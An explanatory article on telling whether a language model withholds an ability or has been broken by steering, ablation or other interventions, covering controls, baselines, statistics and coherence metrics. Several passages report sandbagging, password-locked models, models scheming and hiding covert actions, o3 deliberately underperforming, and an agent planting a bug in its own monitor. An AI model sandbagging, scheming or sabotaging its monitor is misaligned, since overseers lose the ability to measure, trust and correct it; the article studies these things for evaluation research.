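# Telling a model that withholds an ability from one that an intervention has broken

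## What a wrong or missing answer can mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Researchers often make deliberate changes, called interventions, to learn what a model can do and which of its parts are responsible. They may shift its internal state in some direction, delete a part of it, store it in a smaller format, add random noise or give it misleading text. If the effect or behaviour they expected does not appear, they have a null result. Null results are hard to interpret because models in quite different states can produce the same one.

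Suppose an experimenter steers a model, which means adding a fixed push to its internal state, and then asks which gas forms when zinc meets hydrochloric acid (hydrogen). The model writes "the gas the the gas the gas" until it runs out of space. It may not know the chemistry, but this output does not establish that. The model may have answered correctly without the push, and with the push it may also fail to name the capital of France. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reproduces several similar outputs from models that researchers had trained to forget selected material. One model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here", and scored 1 where the model before that training had scored 7 or more.

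### What the interventions change

A model processes text in layers; Llama 3.1 8B, a small model common in this research, has 32. For every token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), where hₗ is the list after layer l and Fₗ is the layer's computation. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, what an early layer adds can persist to the end, and so can anything an experimenter adds. The weights, which are fixed by training and determine what each layer computes, stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations change with every token.

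Steering changes a model's activations. In the method that Raj (2026) studies in *How Far Can You Steer?*, the experimenter collects pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. At a chosen layer, the experimenter subtracts the second example's activations from the first's, then averages the differences across pairs to get a steering vector, v. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the residual stream x with x + αv, where α sets the sign and strength of the push. Raj warns that the same vector can change the intended behaviour and also damage other abilities. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a possible reason. Ordinary inputs keep the activations in or near a small region of their possible values, and the later layers have learned to process only that region, so they can still use the activations after a small push but not after a large one. The paper's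 analysis assumes this, but it would explain the zinc answer.

In an ablation, the experimenter sets a component's activation to zero, overwrites it, or removes the part of the residual stream that lies along a chosen direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction at three points in every layer, so that the model cannot write to it anywhere.

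Quantization and weight noise both change the model's weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, by rounding it to the nearest value the shorter format allows. Weight noise adds a small random number to each weight. Neither is designed to change a particular ability, and both affect the model's response to every prompt until someone restores the original weights.

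An adversarial input changes only the text a model receives. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage designed to mislead them. The passage lowered accuracy, but the explanations stayed coherent. So an intervention can cause fluent wrong answers as well as garbled ones.

### Five explanations of a failure

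Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A person can perform well without being competent, or perform badly despite being competent. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models have mostly worried about good performance without competence.

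*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. From here on, "capacity" means the capabilities a model possesses in this sense, plus those that light training brings out. Including training makes the boundary vaguer, because enough training can teach a model almost anything from nothing.

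Given this distinction, the zinc answer has at least five possible explanations. The least interesting is that the model never had the capacity and would have failed before the experimenter intervened.

Alternatively, the model may have the capacity, but it doesn't reach the output, which makes it a silent model. This can happen for trivial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though they give the right continuation a higher probability than the alternatives.

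A wrong or missing answer can also mean that someone has selectively removed the capacity. Developers attempt this kind of removal, which they call unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) aims to lower the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. It applies its removal method to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because the method's developers were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The selectivity of a removal therefore needs measuring.

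Fourth, the intervention may have damaged the model broadly. The model would then fail at most things, so its failure on zinc would not be evidence of anything specific to zinc. Steering is prone to causing such damage. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour.

Finally, the intervention may have had no effect, so that the model behaves as it did before. An experimenter who tried to elicit a hidden ability and still gets a wrong answer has then learned nothing about whether the model has that ability. Such failures can be hard to detect from outside. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times. Each pass tends to rebuild the content that an ablation removed in the previous pass, so the ablation has to cover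 every remaining pass to be effective. They also found no effect when they ablated one direction, but did find one when they ablated ten.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Coherence is how far an output is readable, on topic and in the form the task requires. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capacity by prompting or training.

| Explanation | Target task | Unrelated task | Output coherence | Later elicitation |
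|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity never there | Fails before and after the intervention | Normal | Normal | Prompts do not help; training has to teach the task from the start |
| Present but unexpressed | Fails in this test, may succeed under another prompt | Normal, unless the silence extends to it | Normal | Quick recovery with the right prompt or a little training |
| Selectively removed | Succeeds before, fails after | Normal | Normal | Little recovery, or slow |
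| Broad damage | Succeeds before, fails after | Falls too | Often low | Prompts do little while the damage lasts |
| Intervention had no effect | As before | As before | As before | As for the unaltered model |

Testing only the altered model cannot show whether a capacity was removed or was never there, so the unaltered model's score is also needed. If the capacity returns quickly after a supposed removal, it was only unexpressed. The predictions are tendencies, because a model can give no answer on one task and also be somewhat damaged on all of them.

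*Thinking Leakage* (2026) reports a mixture of this sort. Steering lowered the accuracy of several reasoning models and made them repeat themselves more, but for most of them the repetition did not drive the loss. The exception was MiniCPM4.1-8B at the stronger setting, where 29% of responses fell into repetition, which accounted for two fifths of the lost accuracy. Most of the questions that set off repetition under steering (84%) also did so in the base model, the version from before the post-training under study. Repeated fragments can therefore be an earlier behavior that the intervention has brought back, so the experimenter with the zinc question should check the earlier model's outputs before calling the fragments damage.

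### Three conclusions that people draw from a null

In the zinc case, the experimenter concluded that the ability was absent. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure supports that conclusion only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model's having the ability. Broad damage explains a string of fragments at least as well, so the conclusion does not follow here. Absence is hard to establish even in an undamaged model, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, because there may always be a successful prompt that nobody has found. An experimenter can offer a record of serious attempts that failed.

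Ablation experiments invite a different claim, that a component is necessary for the chemistry because removing it makes the right answer disappear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits the claim to necessity on a distribution, which ablation suggests only for inputs like those in the test. The answer can also disappear because the removal caused broad damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch makes the singing break down at once, but after a permanent lesion there the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate loss exaggerates the region's own role.

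If the ability survives the ablation, the component may still be important, because models often hold the same information in several places. After an ablation of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues note that the amount varies from input to input. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablation often produced false negatives, in part because the model could re-derive from one token what the ablation had removed at another.

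*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point mathematically, for an idealised model. It compares ablating weights with patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two measure different quantities, and where the model stores information redundantly, they can disagree even when the data has no noise. So a failed ablation doesn't prove that the component is unimportant, and a successful patch doesn't prove that it is necessary. Even a long unsuccessful search for the responsible part rules out only the interventions tried, as *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) acknowledges about its own search.

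The most serious mistake is probably to conclude that a broken model is safe. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector taken from a version of the model they had trained on insecure code, and gave it 313 harmful requests. They counted one answer that was both harmful and coherent at steering strength 1, 117 at strength 2.5, and none at strength 5. Someone who had tested only strength 5 could have reported a perfect safety score, but just 4 of the 313 outputs at that strength passed the coherence threshold. The unsteered model also scored zero, but for a different reason, since the judge classed all 313 of its answers as refusals.

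A coherence check would catch the garbled model, but it would not help with the problem in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. After OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming, the model took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. OpenAI calls the disappearance of bad behaviour ambiguous, because such training may remove scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and the two look alike from outside.

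### Models whose hidden ability is known

To test whether a method can tell a model that withholds an ability from one that lacks it, researchers need models for which they already know the answer. They mainly use password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues train these to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a weak model's answers when it doesn't. For programming tasks, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, whenever the password was missing. The locked model writes bad code without the password, but the experimenter can supply the password at any time to check that it can still write good code.

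*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team made models that hid abilities unless given a password, and another team tried to identify them. To count as hiding an ability, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, by a statistically significant margin, and the password could not hint at how to solve the task. A model that had lost the ability would not pass this check, which an ordinary failed test lacks.

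These models are also a limited test because their lock is artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password is a simple rule, whereas an ability that goes unexpressed for natural reasons may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Such an ability may also be less prominent in the model than one the researchers have just trained to a high standard, and so harder to bring out. A method that works on locked models, as light training often does, may therefore work less well on abilities that go unexpressed naturally.

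Performing below capacity on an evaluation is usually called sandbagging. The word suggests a motive, but a model can underperform without one. A password-locked model, for example, only does what its training examples taught it. Taylor and colleagues list other ways developers could cause sandbagging by accident. Shallow unlearning may hide knowledge it was supposed to erase, and training against refusals may replace open refusals with quiet underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

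A model may also give a wrong answer because it is confused. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a hypothetical coding agent that puts a bug into the program that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and the right fix depends on which it was. Similarly, o3 deliberately does badly at arithmetic in some test settings, and researchers publicly disagree about whether it does so to avoid consequences for its deployment or because it takes the prompt as a request to fail. Under either explanation, the low score is not evidence that o3 cannot do the arithmetic.

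## Designing the test so that a null result can be read

The zinc question alone cannot show which explanation of the garbled answer is right. An experimenter needs other evidence as well, and much of it is easiest to plan before the first run. A plan might look like this:

1. Put the question, and others like it, to the unaltered model in the same format, with several prompts, and record the score.
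2. Write down everything that could produce a wrong answer, with an observation that would count against each possibility.
3. Choose a measurement that will show whether the steering really changed what it was meant to change (a manipulation check).
4. Find a case with a known effect and confirm that the same procedure detects it (a positive control).
5. Decide how many questions to ask and what result will count as a null.

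### What the unaltered model can do

A low baseline can make an intervention look ineffective. Wang and Reid considered this possibility for Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs a block of four layers sixteen times. They gave it prompts whose answers depend on an intermediate concept, swapped that concept for another inside the model, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The swap worked in 13% of trials on Huginn and 42% on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model without loops. On a related test with two-step questions, it worked in 6% and 52%. Huginn's low rates could mean that it lacks the internal concepts the swap acts on, but they could also reflect its low baselines. Without any intervention, Huginn scored 44% on the concept task and 28% on the two-step questions, the lowest of the three models in the study. Wang and Reid call this a capability floor, meaning that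 an intervention can't show an effect on a task the model can't do.

The floor probably explains only part of the gap. On the two-step questions, Qwen's success rate under the swap was about four fifths of its unaltered score (52% against 63%), while Huginn's was about one fifth (6% against 28%). Dividing by the baseline is a crude correction, but the raw figures are harder to compare.

The baseline also has to come from the same set-up as the altered runs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B handles requests that conflict mildly with its values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On a hosted service, the model responded to 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The interventions needed direct access to the weights, so Jalal-Kamali ran a separate copy and first gave it 50 of the requests with the steering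 strength set to zero. This copy asked for clarification on 40% of them, and 48 of its 50 responses received the same label as before. Without this check, a difference between the two copies could have been mistaken for an effect of steering.

A baseline from a single prompt can mislead too. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests whether models can use images to choose control actions. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave its most common action 98% of the time under one prompt, but only 49% when asked to reason first. The paper concludes that a null from one prompt is not evidence about the model, though it warns that more varied actions don't prove the model is using the image. Scores can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In two identical runs half an hour apart, one of Kimi-K3's scores went from 0.160 to −0.021. It is therefore worth running the unaltered model at least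 twice to learn how much its score varies without any intervention.

A baseline of zero is sometimes what the experimenter needs. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steered models sometimes correct themselves and try again to answer. Without steering, the models did this in none of 7,892 trials, which is good evidence that the steering causes it.

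### What the instrument can detect

A model that does the task well can still score near zero if the measurement misses what the model is doing. Wang and Reid read internal states with a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates how the state at one layer influences a later one and translates that state into words. They asked models to hold lists of 20 words in mind and counted how many the lens could recover. It recovered 2.4 from Ouro, 1.8 from Huginn and 0.7 from Qwen, against about 25 in the study they were following. It would be odd if Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, really held the fewest words. Reading the same states by another method roughly doubled the counts, to 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. Because the models' memory cannot have changed between the two readings, Wang and Reid treat the low counts as readout bounds, or limits on what the instrument can extract.

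When they asked the three models to bring an absent concept to mind, the lens showed no sign of it in any of them. But the lens measures only a state's influence on the output, so it gives a reading near zero for content that isn't currently affecting the next token. It cannot distinguish a concept the model isn't holding from one it holds without using, and more trials with the same lens would not help.

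Problems like these are easier to catch if the experimenter lists the rival explanations in advance. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied three models that control a simulated robot as it follows a person. When a sudden rotation turned the robot away, the models often failed to turn it back. They might have failed to detect the rotation, lost the information before the decision, or had the information and not used it, and each of these failures would call for a different repair.

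It was also possible that the robot's ordinary movements were too limited for it to recover. To test this, Zlotnikov and colleagues had a simple scripted controller steer the robot. Given the true direction of an abrupt rotation, the controller found the person again within 20 steps in 87–98% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When a coin flip chose the direction, it succeeded in 50–65%. The robot could therefore recover if the model turned it the right way. Zlotnikov and colleagues could also read the direction of the rotation from the models' internal states at the point of decision, so the main remaining question was whether the models used it.

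### Checking that the intervention happened

An intervention that never runs will also produce a null result. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) worked with a small model (25.7 million parameters) trained to answer questions about cause and effect. On some problems the model followed a misleading correlation, even though its activations contained the correct causal structure. To fix this, Xun built a detector that judged whether a problem needed correcting and, if so, triggered an edit to the activations.

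In calibration, the detector never fired on validation problems that needed no edit, and Xun describes the calibration statistics as perfect. But the detector caught only half of the problems that did need the edit, and the calibration set had just nine of those, which was arguably a warning sign. On new problems, it fired in none of the 2,400 generations that needed the edit and in 6.9–7.3% of those that didn't, so the system was identical to the unaltered model where the edit mattered. Xun first interpreted the result to mean that the edit disturbed the model without helping it. Only the records of individual generations showed that the edit had never been applied where it was needed.

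Xun then removed the detector and applied a version of the edit to every problem. This reduced the model's pull towards the misleading answer from 0.382 to 0.264, still far above the target of 0.08. The experiment with the detector could not have shown this partial effect. Counting how often the edit ran would have revealed the problem with that experiment at once.

Jalal-Kamali's ablations include a check of this kind. Removing the fitted direction associated with clarifying questions reduced them from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. The random removal still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions, so the number of clarifying questions didn't stay nearly the same because the edit had failed to reach the output. This doesn't show that the two edits were equally strong, since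 removing the fitted direction changed the wording of every completion.

Comparing texts can miss an intervention's effect. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable token, so the probabilities can shift while the text stays identical. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore measures next-token probabilities as well, and does not treat identical text as evidence that the intervention had no effect. Eftekharizadeh also declines to keep raising the intervention's strength until the text changes, because that would be searching for a setting that gives the wanted result.

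### Trying the test on a known effect

A manipulation check shows that the intervention changed something, but the experiment might still be unable to detect the effect of interest. A positive control tests whether it can. When an experiment tries to bring out a hidden ability, a password-locked model is a natural choice of control. When it steers a model against evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), the control can be a model trained to behave differently when it detects a test.

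Zlotnikov and colleagues included a positive control when they tested whether the robot models act on the rotation that they register. At the point of decision, they pushed the internal state along the direction that encodes the rotation, as if the rotation had been larger. If the models used this information, the push should have strengthened the turn back. They also made 20 pushes of the same length in random directions, to measure how much an arbitrary push changes the robot's turn. For the positive control, they pushed along the direction that encodes the person's position, which the models ought to use if they use anything at that point.

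The positive control moved the turn in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the other three "give no reading", because a push at that point had no measurable effect even when it should have. In the six readable combinations, pushing along the rotation direction never strengthened the turn back. In two of the three unreadable ones, the rotation push moved the turn by a statistically detectable amount, but no further than some of the random directions did. Without the random directions for comparison, this could have looked like a small real effect.

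The six readable combinations are not equally convincing. For the model Uni-NaVid on one dataset, the positive control shifted the preference between left and right by 2.05 in log-odds, while the random directions shifted it by at most about 0.05. For OmTrackVLA on the same dataset, the positive control moved the turn by 0.011 standard deviations, and one random direction moved it by 0.012. A null result from OmTrackVLA on this dataset deserves much less weight, even though the positive control formally passed.

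A positive control can also fail outright. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many components that researchers label by concept. It ablated 405 features to test whether removing each one mainly hurt predictions of its associated concept. Removal had this effect for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of comparison features with similar activity. The other 55% of the 405 might have had no such role, or the test might have missed it.

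To validate the test, the study constructed directions that should affect a chosen concept. In both set-ups with Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of them. In both set-ups with the larger Pythia-410M, ablating the directions often had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test, and a failure on that model is hard to interpret. The 90% figure applies only to effects like the constructed ones, which may be stronger than those of ordinary features. When the study activated features where they are normally inactive, instead of ablating them, 65% had the expected effect, so a feature that fails the ablation test may still matter.

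The scoring method also needs testing on known cases. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) treated part of their results in *SteerCheck* as only descriptive after their automatic judge failed calibration.

### How much a zero rules out

Suppose the experiment passes these checks and the behaviour never appears. It may still be too rare for the test to have caught. If its true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

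p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the highest rate still compatible with zero events, at one-sided 95% confidence. For 50 trials it is about 5.8%, and for 300 trials about 1%. A model that never sabotages its task in 50 attempts could therefore still do so about once in every 17.

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, people who monitor drug safety use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, since the drug may still cause it. The rule assumes 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact expression that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit after zero events in 50 trials is 8.8%.

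A small sample with no successes can't rule out a substantial success rate. Wang and Reid cite Huginn's failure in all 8 attempts to name the author of a passage as an example of a capability floor. By the formula, 8 failures in 8 attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%.

The n in the formula should count only trials in which the behaviour could have appeared. The steering experiment by Cao and colleagues found no harmful answers at strength 5. That seems to put the rate of harmful answers below about 1% if all 313 outputs count, but the rate could be as high as 53% if only the 4 coherent ones do.

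Trials also provide less evidence when their results are correlated. Xun's 2,400 generations came from only 50 problems, and the detector never fired. If the generations were independent, the upper limit on its firing rate would be about 0.12%. If generations from the same problem tend to give the same result, the effective number of trials is closer to 50 and the limit rises towards 5.8%.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing how many items to test. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Jalal-Kamali calculates that 100 items give an 87% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour with a true rate of 2%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 items.

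A comparison of two conditions can miss a very large effect if it uses too few items. For a behaviour that occurs on 30% of items in one condition and never in the other, Jalal-Kamali puts the power at 1.7% with 20 items and 92% with 50. These figures assume a strict significance threshold of 0.001, to allow for the study's 330 comparisons. The test uses only the items on which the two conditions differ, and to reach the threshold at least eleven items must differ, all in the same direction. With 20 items, a 30-point difference yields about six, so a study of that size would almost certainly have reported a null.

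### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A conventional significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. When the data would not be surprising, researchers often report that there was no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this a fundamental misinterpretation, because a real effect also gives a non-significant result when the sample is too small or the data too variable. No standard test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter.

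*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, δ. The researcher then runs two tests, one to reject an effect of −δ or lower and one to reject an effect of +δ or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the effect as practically zero. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

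Choosing δ is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, in which patients with lower back pain rate their pain on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers use a difference of 9 millimetres because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. Experiments on language models seldom have such a convention, so the experimenter has to argue for a value.

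Jalal-Kamali's random ablation shows how much the choice can matter. In one half of the data, clarifying questions went from 21 to 19 of 50, and the labels of four responses changed. The difference is far from statistically significant, and Jalal-Kamali writes that removing a random direction "changes nothing". But a rough 90% interval runs from a fall of 10.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, so the claim of equivalence would narrowly fail with δ at 10 points. No labels changed in the other half. With the halves combined, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1, and the claim succeeds. The effect is much smaller in both analyses than the falls of 24 and 36 points from removing the fitted direction.

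If the experimenter picks δ after seeing the interval, almost any null result can pass. Xun guarded against this before collecting the data by archiving the thresholds, with a digital fingerprint of each file, and the exact sentence to publish for each possible outcome. The system with the detector passed two of its five criteria, and without those commitments it would have been easy to focus the paper on those two.

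Even a successful equivalence test supports only a narrow conclusion. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64–68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their choice. To test whether the explanation still depended on the sentence, Eftekharizadeh removed the direction that encodes which option the expert favoured. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the option named in the sentence, the effect of the removal on Qwen3-1.7B was 0.0000 (95% interval −0.0029 to 0.0030).

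Eftekharizadeh had set ±0.10 in advance as practically zero for the comparison directions, and this interval would fall within those bounds and is many times narrower. Yet Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's dependence on the sentence is "not established". The information could reach the explanation by a route that the removal left intact. Similarly, an equivalence test on the zinc question could show that a steering vector makes practically no difference to the model's chemistry score, but not that the model knows no chemistry.

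## Measuring whether the output is still intact

An experimenter should check whether the steered model still writes normally before interpreting a wrong answer about zinc, because broad damage often lowers coherence. The parts of coherence can fail separately, so an output can be readable but off topic, or on topic but in a form that the scoring program can't use. A model can also lose much of its accuracy while still writing clearly, and a coherence measure alone won't detect this. Researchers therefore use several measures that detect different kinds of damage.

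### Perplexity and repetition

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The scoring model assigns each token yₜ a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

H = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) and perplexity = e^H.

A perplexity of 10 means the scoring model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Random strings of words have very high perplexity. The steered model should not score its own text, because it may assign high probability to its own odd phrases. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, score steered text with the unsteered model. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, use a separate model.

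Perplexity would probably miss the damage in the zinc answer. Once a text has repeated "the gas" a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so a loop can have normal or even low perplexity. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen model steered towards formal writing. At one steering strength the model wrote "The singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular" and continued in the same way, but the perplexity was only 1.15 times the unsteered level, far below the study's cutoff of ten times for discarding outputs. A second scoring model gave a similar result.

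Perplexity can also be high when nothing is wrong. Macocco and colleagues point out that fluent text in a complex style is hard to predict. A model steered to talk like a pirate might therefore score badly even if it imitated one well.

The type-token ratio measures repetition by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. For "the gas the the gas the gas" it is 2/7, or about 0.29, while a short normal sentence about hydrogen could score 1. Macocco and colleagues found that this ratio tracked fluency, as rated by a large language model, more closely than perplexity did. But even normal texts reuse more words as they get longer, so the ratio only allows a fair comparison between texts of similar length. Steering can change the length too. In one set-up that Herbster and colleagues tested, strong steering lengthened the answers from about 360 tokens to about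 1,000.

Some repetition appears only in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion for ten turns, at a fixed strength on every token. The share of repeated four-item sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. A test with one question per conversation would have missed this. They also report unsteered conversations for comparison, since models reuse more of their earlier text as a conversation gets longer, even without steering.

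A repetition count can't detect nonsense that doesn't repeat. A list of random words would score well on type-token ratio but badly on perplexity, so the two measures work better together.

### Valid answer format

If a task allows only a few answers, the experimenter can check whether the model still gives one of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this check as a coherence gate, interpreting an intervention's effect only if the output passes. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They then ablated 16 sparse-autoencoder features that the probe relied on and that the model's answer was sensitive to.

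The ablation changed the answer on about 12% of statements, while ablating 16 random features changed it on about 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the answers had really changed and the model had not degraded.

The gate rules out fragments like those in the zinc answer, but a model that answered "True" to everything would also pass. Even before the ablation, Gemma answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements in one part of the study. Damage is hard to see in one-word answers, because a model can lose the ability to judge a statement and still answer "True" or "False".

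Tiwari and colleagues also take the direction of the changes as a sign that the features have a specific causal role. Of the 90 answers that changed in that part of the study, 86 went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. But most of this imbalance could have arisen because there were so many "True" answers to change. If 90 changes had fallen at random among the 800 statements, about 80 would have gone from "True" to "False". The comparison with other ablations is better evidence against general damage. Ablating a different set of 16 features removed more than twice as much of the activation but changed only about 6% of answers.

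Accuracy fell from 40% to 33% in this experiment, but the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so it may have known less or followed the instruction better. A useful follow-up would repeat the ablation with an instruction to answer truthfully and score true and false statements separately. A model that says "True" to everything would then get all of the true statements right and all of the false ones wrong.

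### Ratings by another language model

For longer answers, researchers often ask a second language model, called a judge, to rate coherence. A judge can detect failures that simpler counts miss. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B was asked how to recycle household items. When the researchers prompted the model to be humorous instead of steering it, the answer had some odd jokes and scored 78 out of 100 for coherence. When they steered it towards humour at strength 1, the answer drifted to Bruce Willis and film plots and scored 46. A repetition count might well have missed this failure, because the text varies from sentence to sentence.

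The meaning of a coherence score depends on the judge's instructions. Izawa and colleagues tell their judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, so a completely wrong answer can score 100. This is useful for interpreting a null result, because otherwise an intact model that lacks the relevant knowledge would look damaged. But under the same instructions, only an answer with no hallucinations can score 100, and it is hard to see how a judge could apply that rule while ignoring correctness.

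Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, had a judge rate coherence and relevance separately for 50 behaviours. Steering lowered both. Mean coherence was 49.3, as mentioned earlier, against about 88 with prompts, and mean relevance was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Bas and Novak report that steered models often abandoned the question and turned entirely to the steered behaviour. The prompted models were asked for the same behaviours, so the gap is unlikely to come only from the strangeness of behaviours such as answering as a pirate. A mean of 49.3 could come from answers that are all somewhat muddled or from a mixture of intact and ruined ones, and an experimenter would treat these cases differently.

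Combining the ratings into one number can hide whether a model is broken. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the target concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any rating is zero. A garbled answer that expresses the concept therefore gets zero, and so does a fluent, relevant answer on which the steering had no effect, even though the model may be broken in the first case and working normally in the second.

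Yang and colleagues also report each rating separately and compare it with the unsteered model's. They found that side effects tended to be larger on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts than on English ones, mainly lower relevance and fluency, even though the steering often still worked. A good coherence score on one set of prompts may therefore not hold on another.

Judges also make mistakes. Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 texts themselves and measured how well their scores agreed with the judge's. They used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Kappa was 0.62 for fluency but only 0.46 for following instructions, compared with an average of 0.82 between the human raters. Much of the disagreement came from texts that the judge rated clearly relevant and the humans rated only weakly relevant. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", some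 texts only explained what the word "belief" means.

Izawa and colleagues report 92% agreement between people and their judge on coherence, but the test was easy because each pair had one text that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. The result is little evidence that the judge can tell a 45 from a 55, which a cut-off of 50 requires. The human raters also noticed that low-scoring texts often had words in capitals and no line breaks, so some low scores might reflect style as much as incoherence.

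### Unrelated benchmarks

Evaluators can also give the altered model tasks that the intervention was not supposed to affect. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A large drop in the score suggests general damage, but studies disagree about how well MMLU detects it.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found large falls in accuracy and coherence under Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into changes to a model's sparse-autoencoder features. They tested 14 such descriptions on 171 MMLU questions and had the models reason in writing before answering. The unaltered 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64% for accuracy and 4.57 for coherence on a five-point scale. It scored 66% and 4.62 when a prompt asked for the behaviour, and 46% and 2.24 under Auto Steer.

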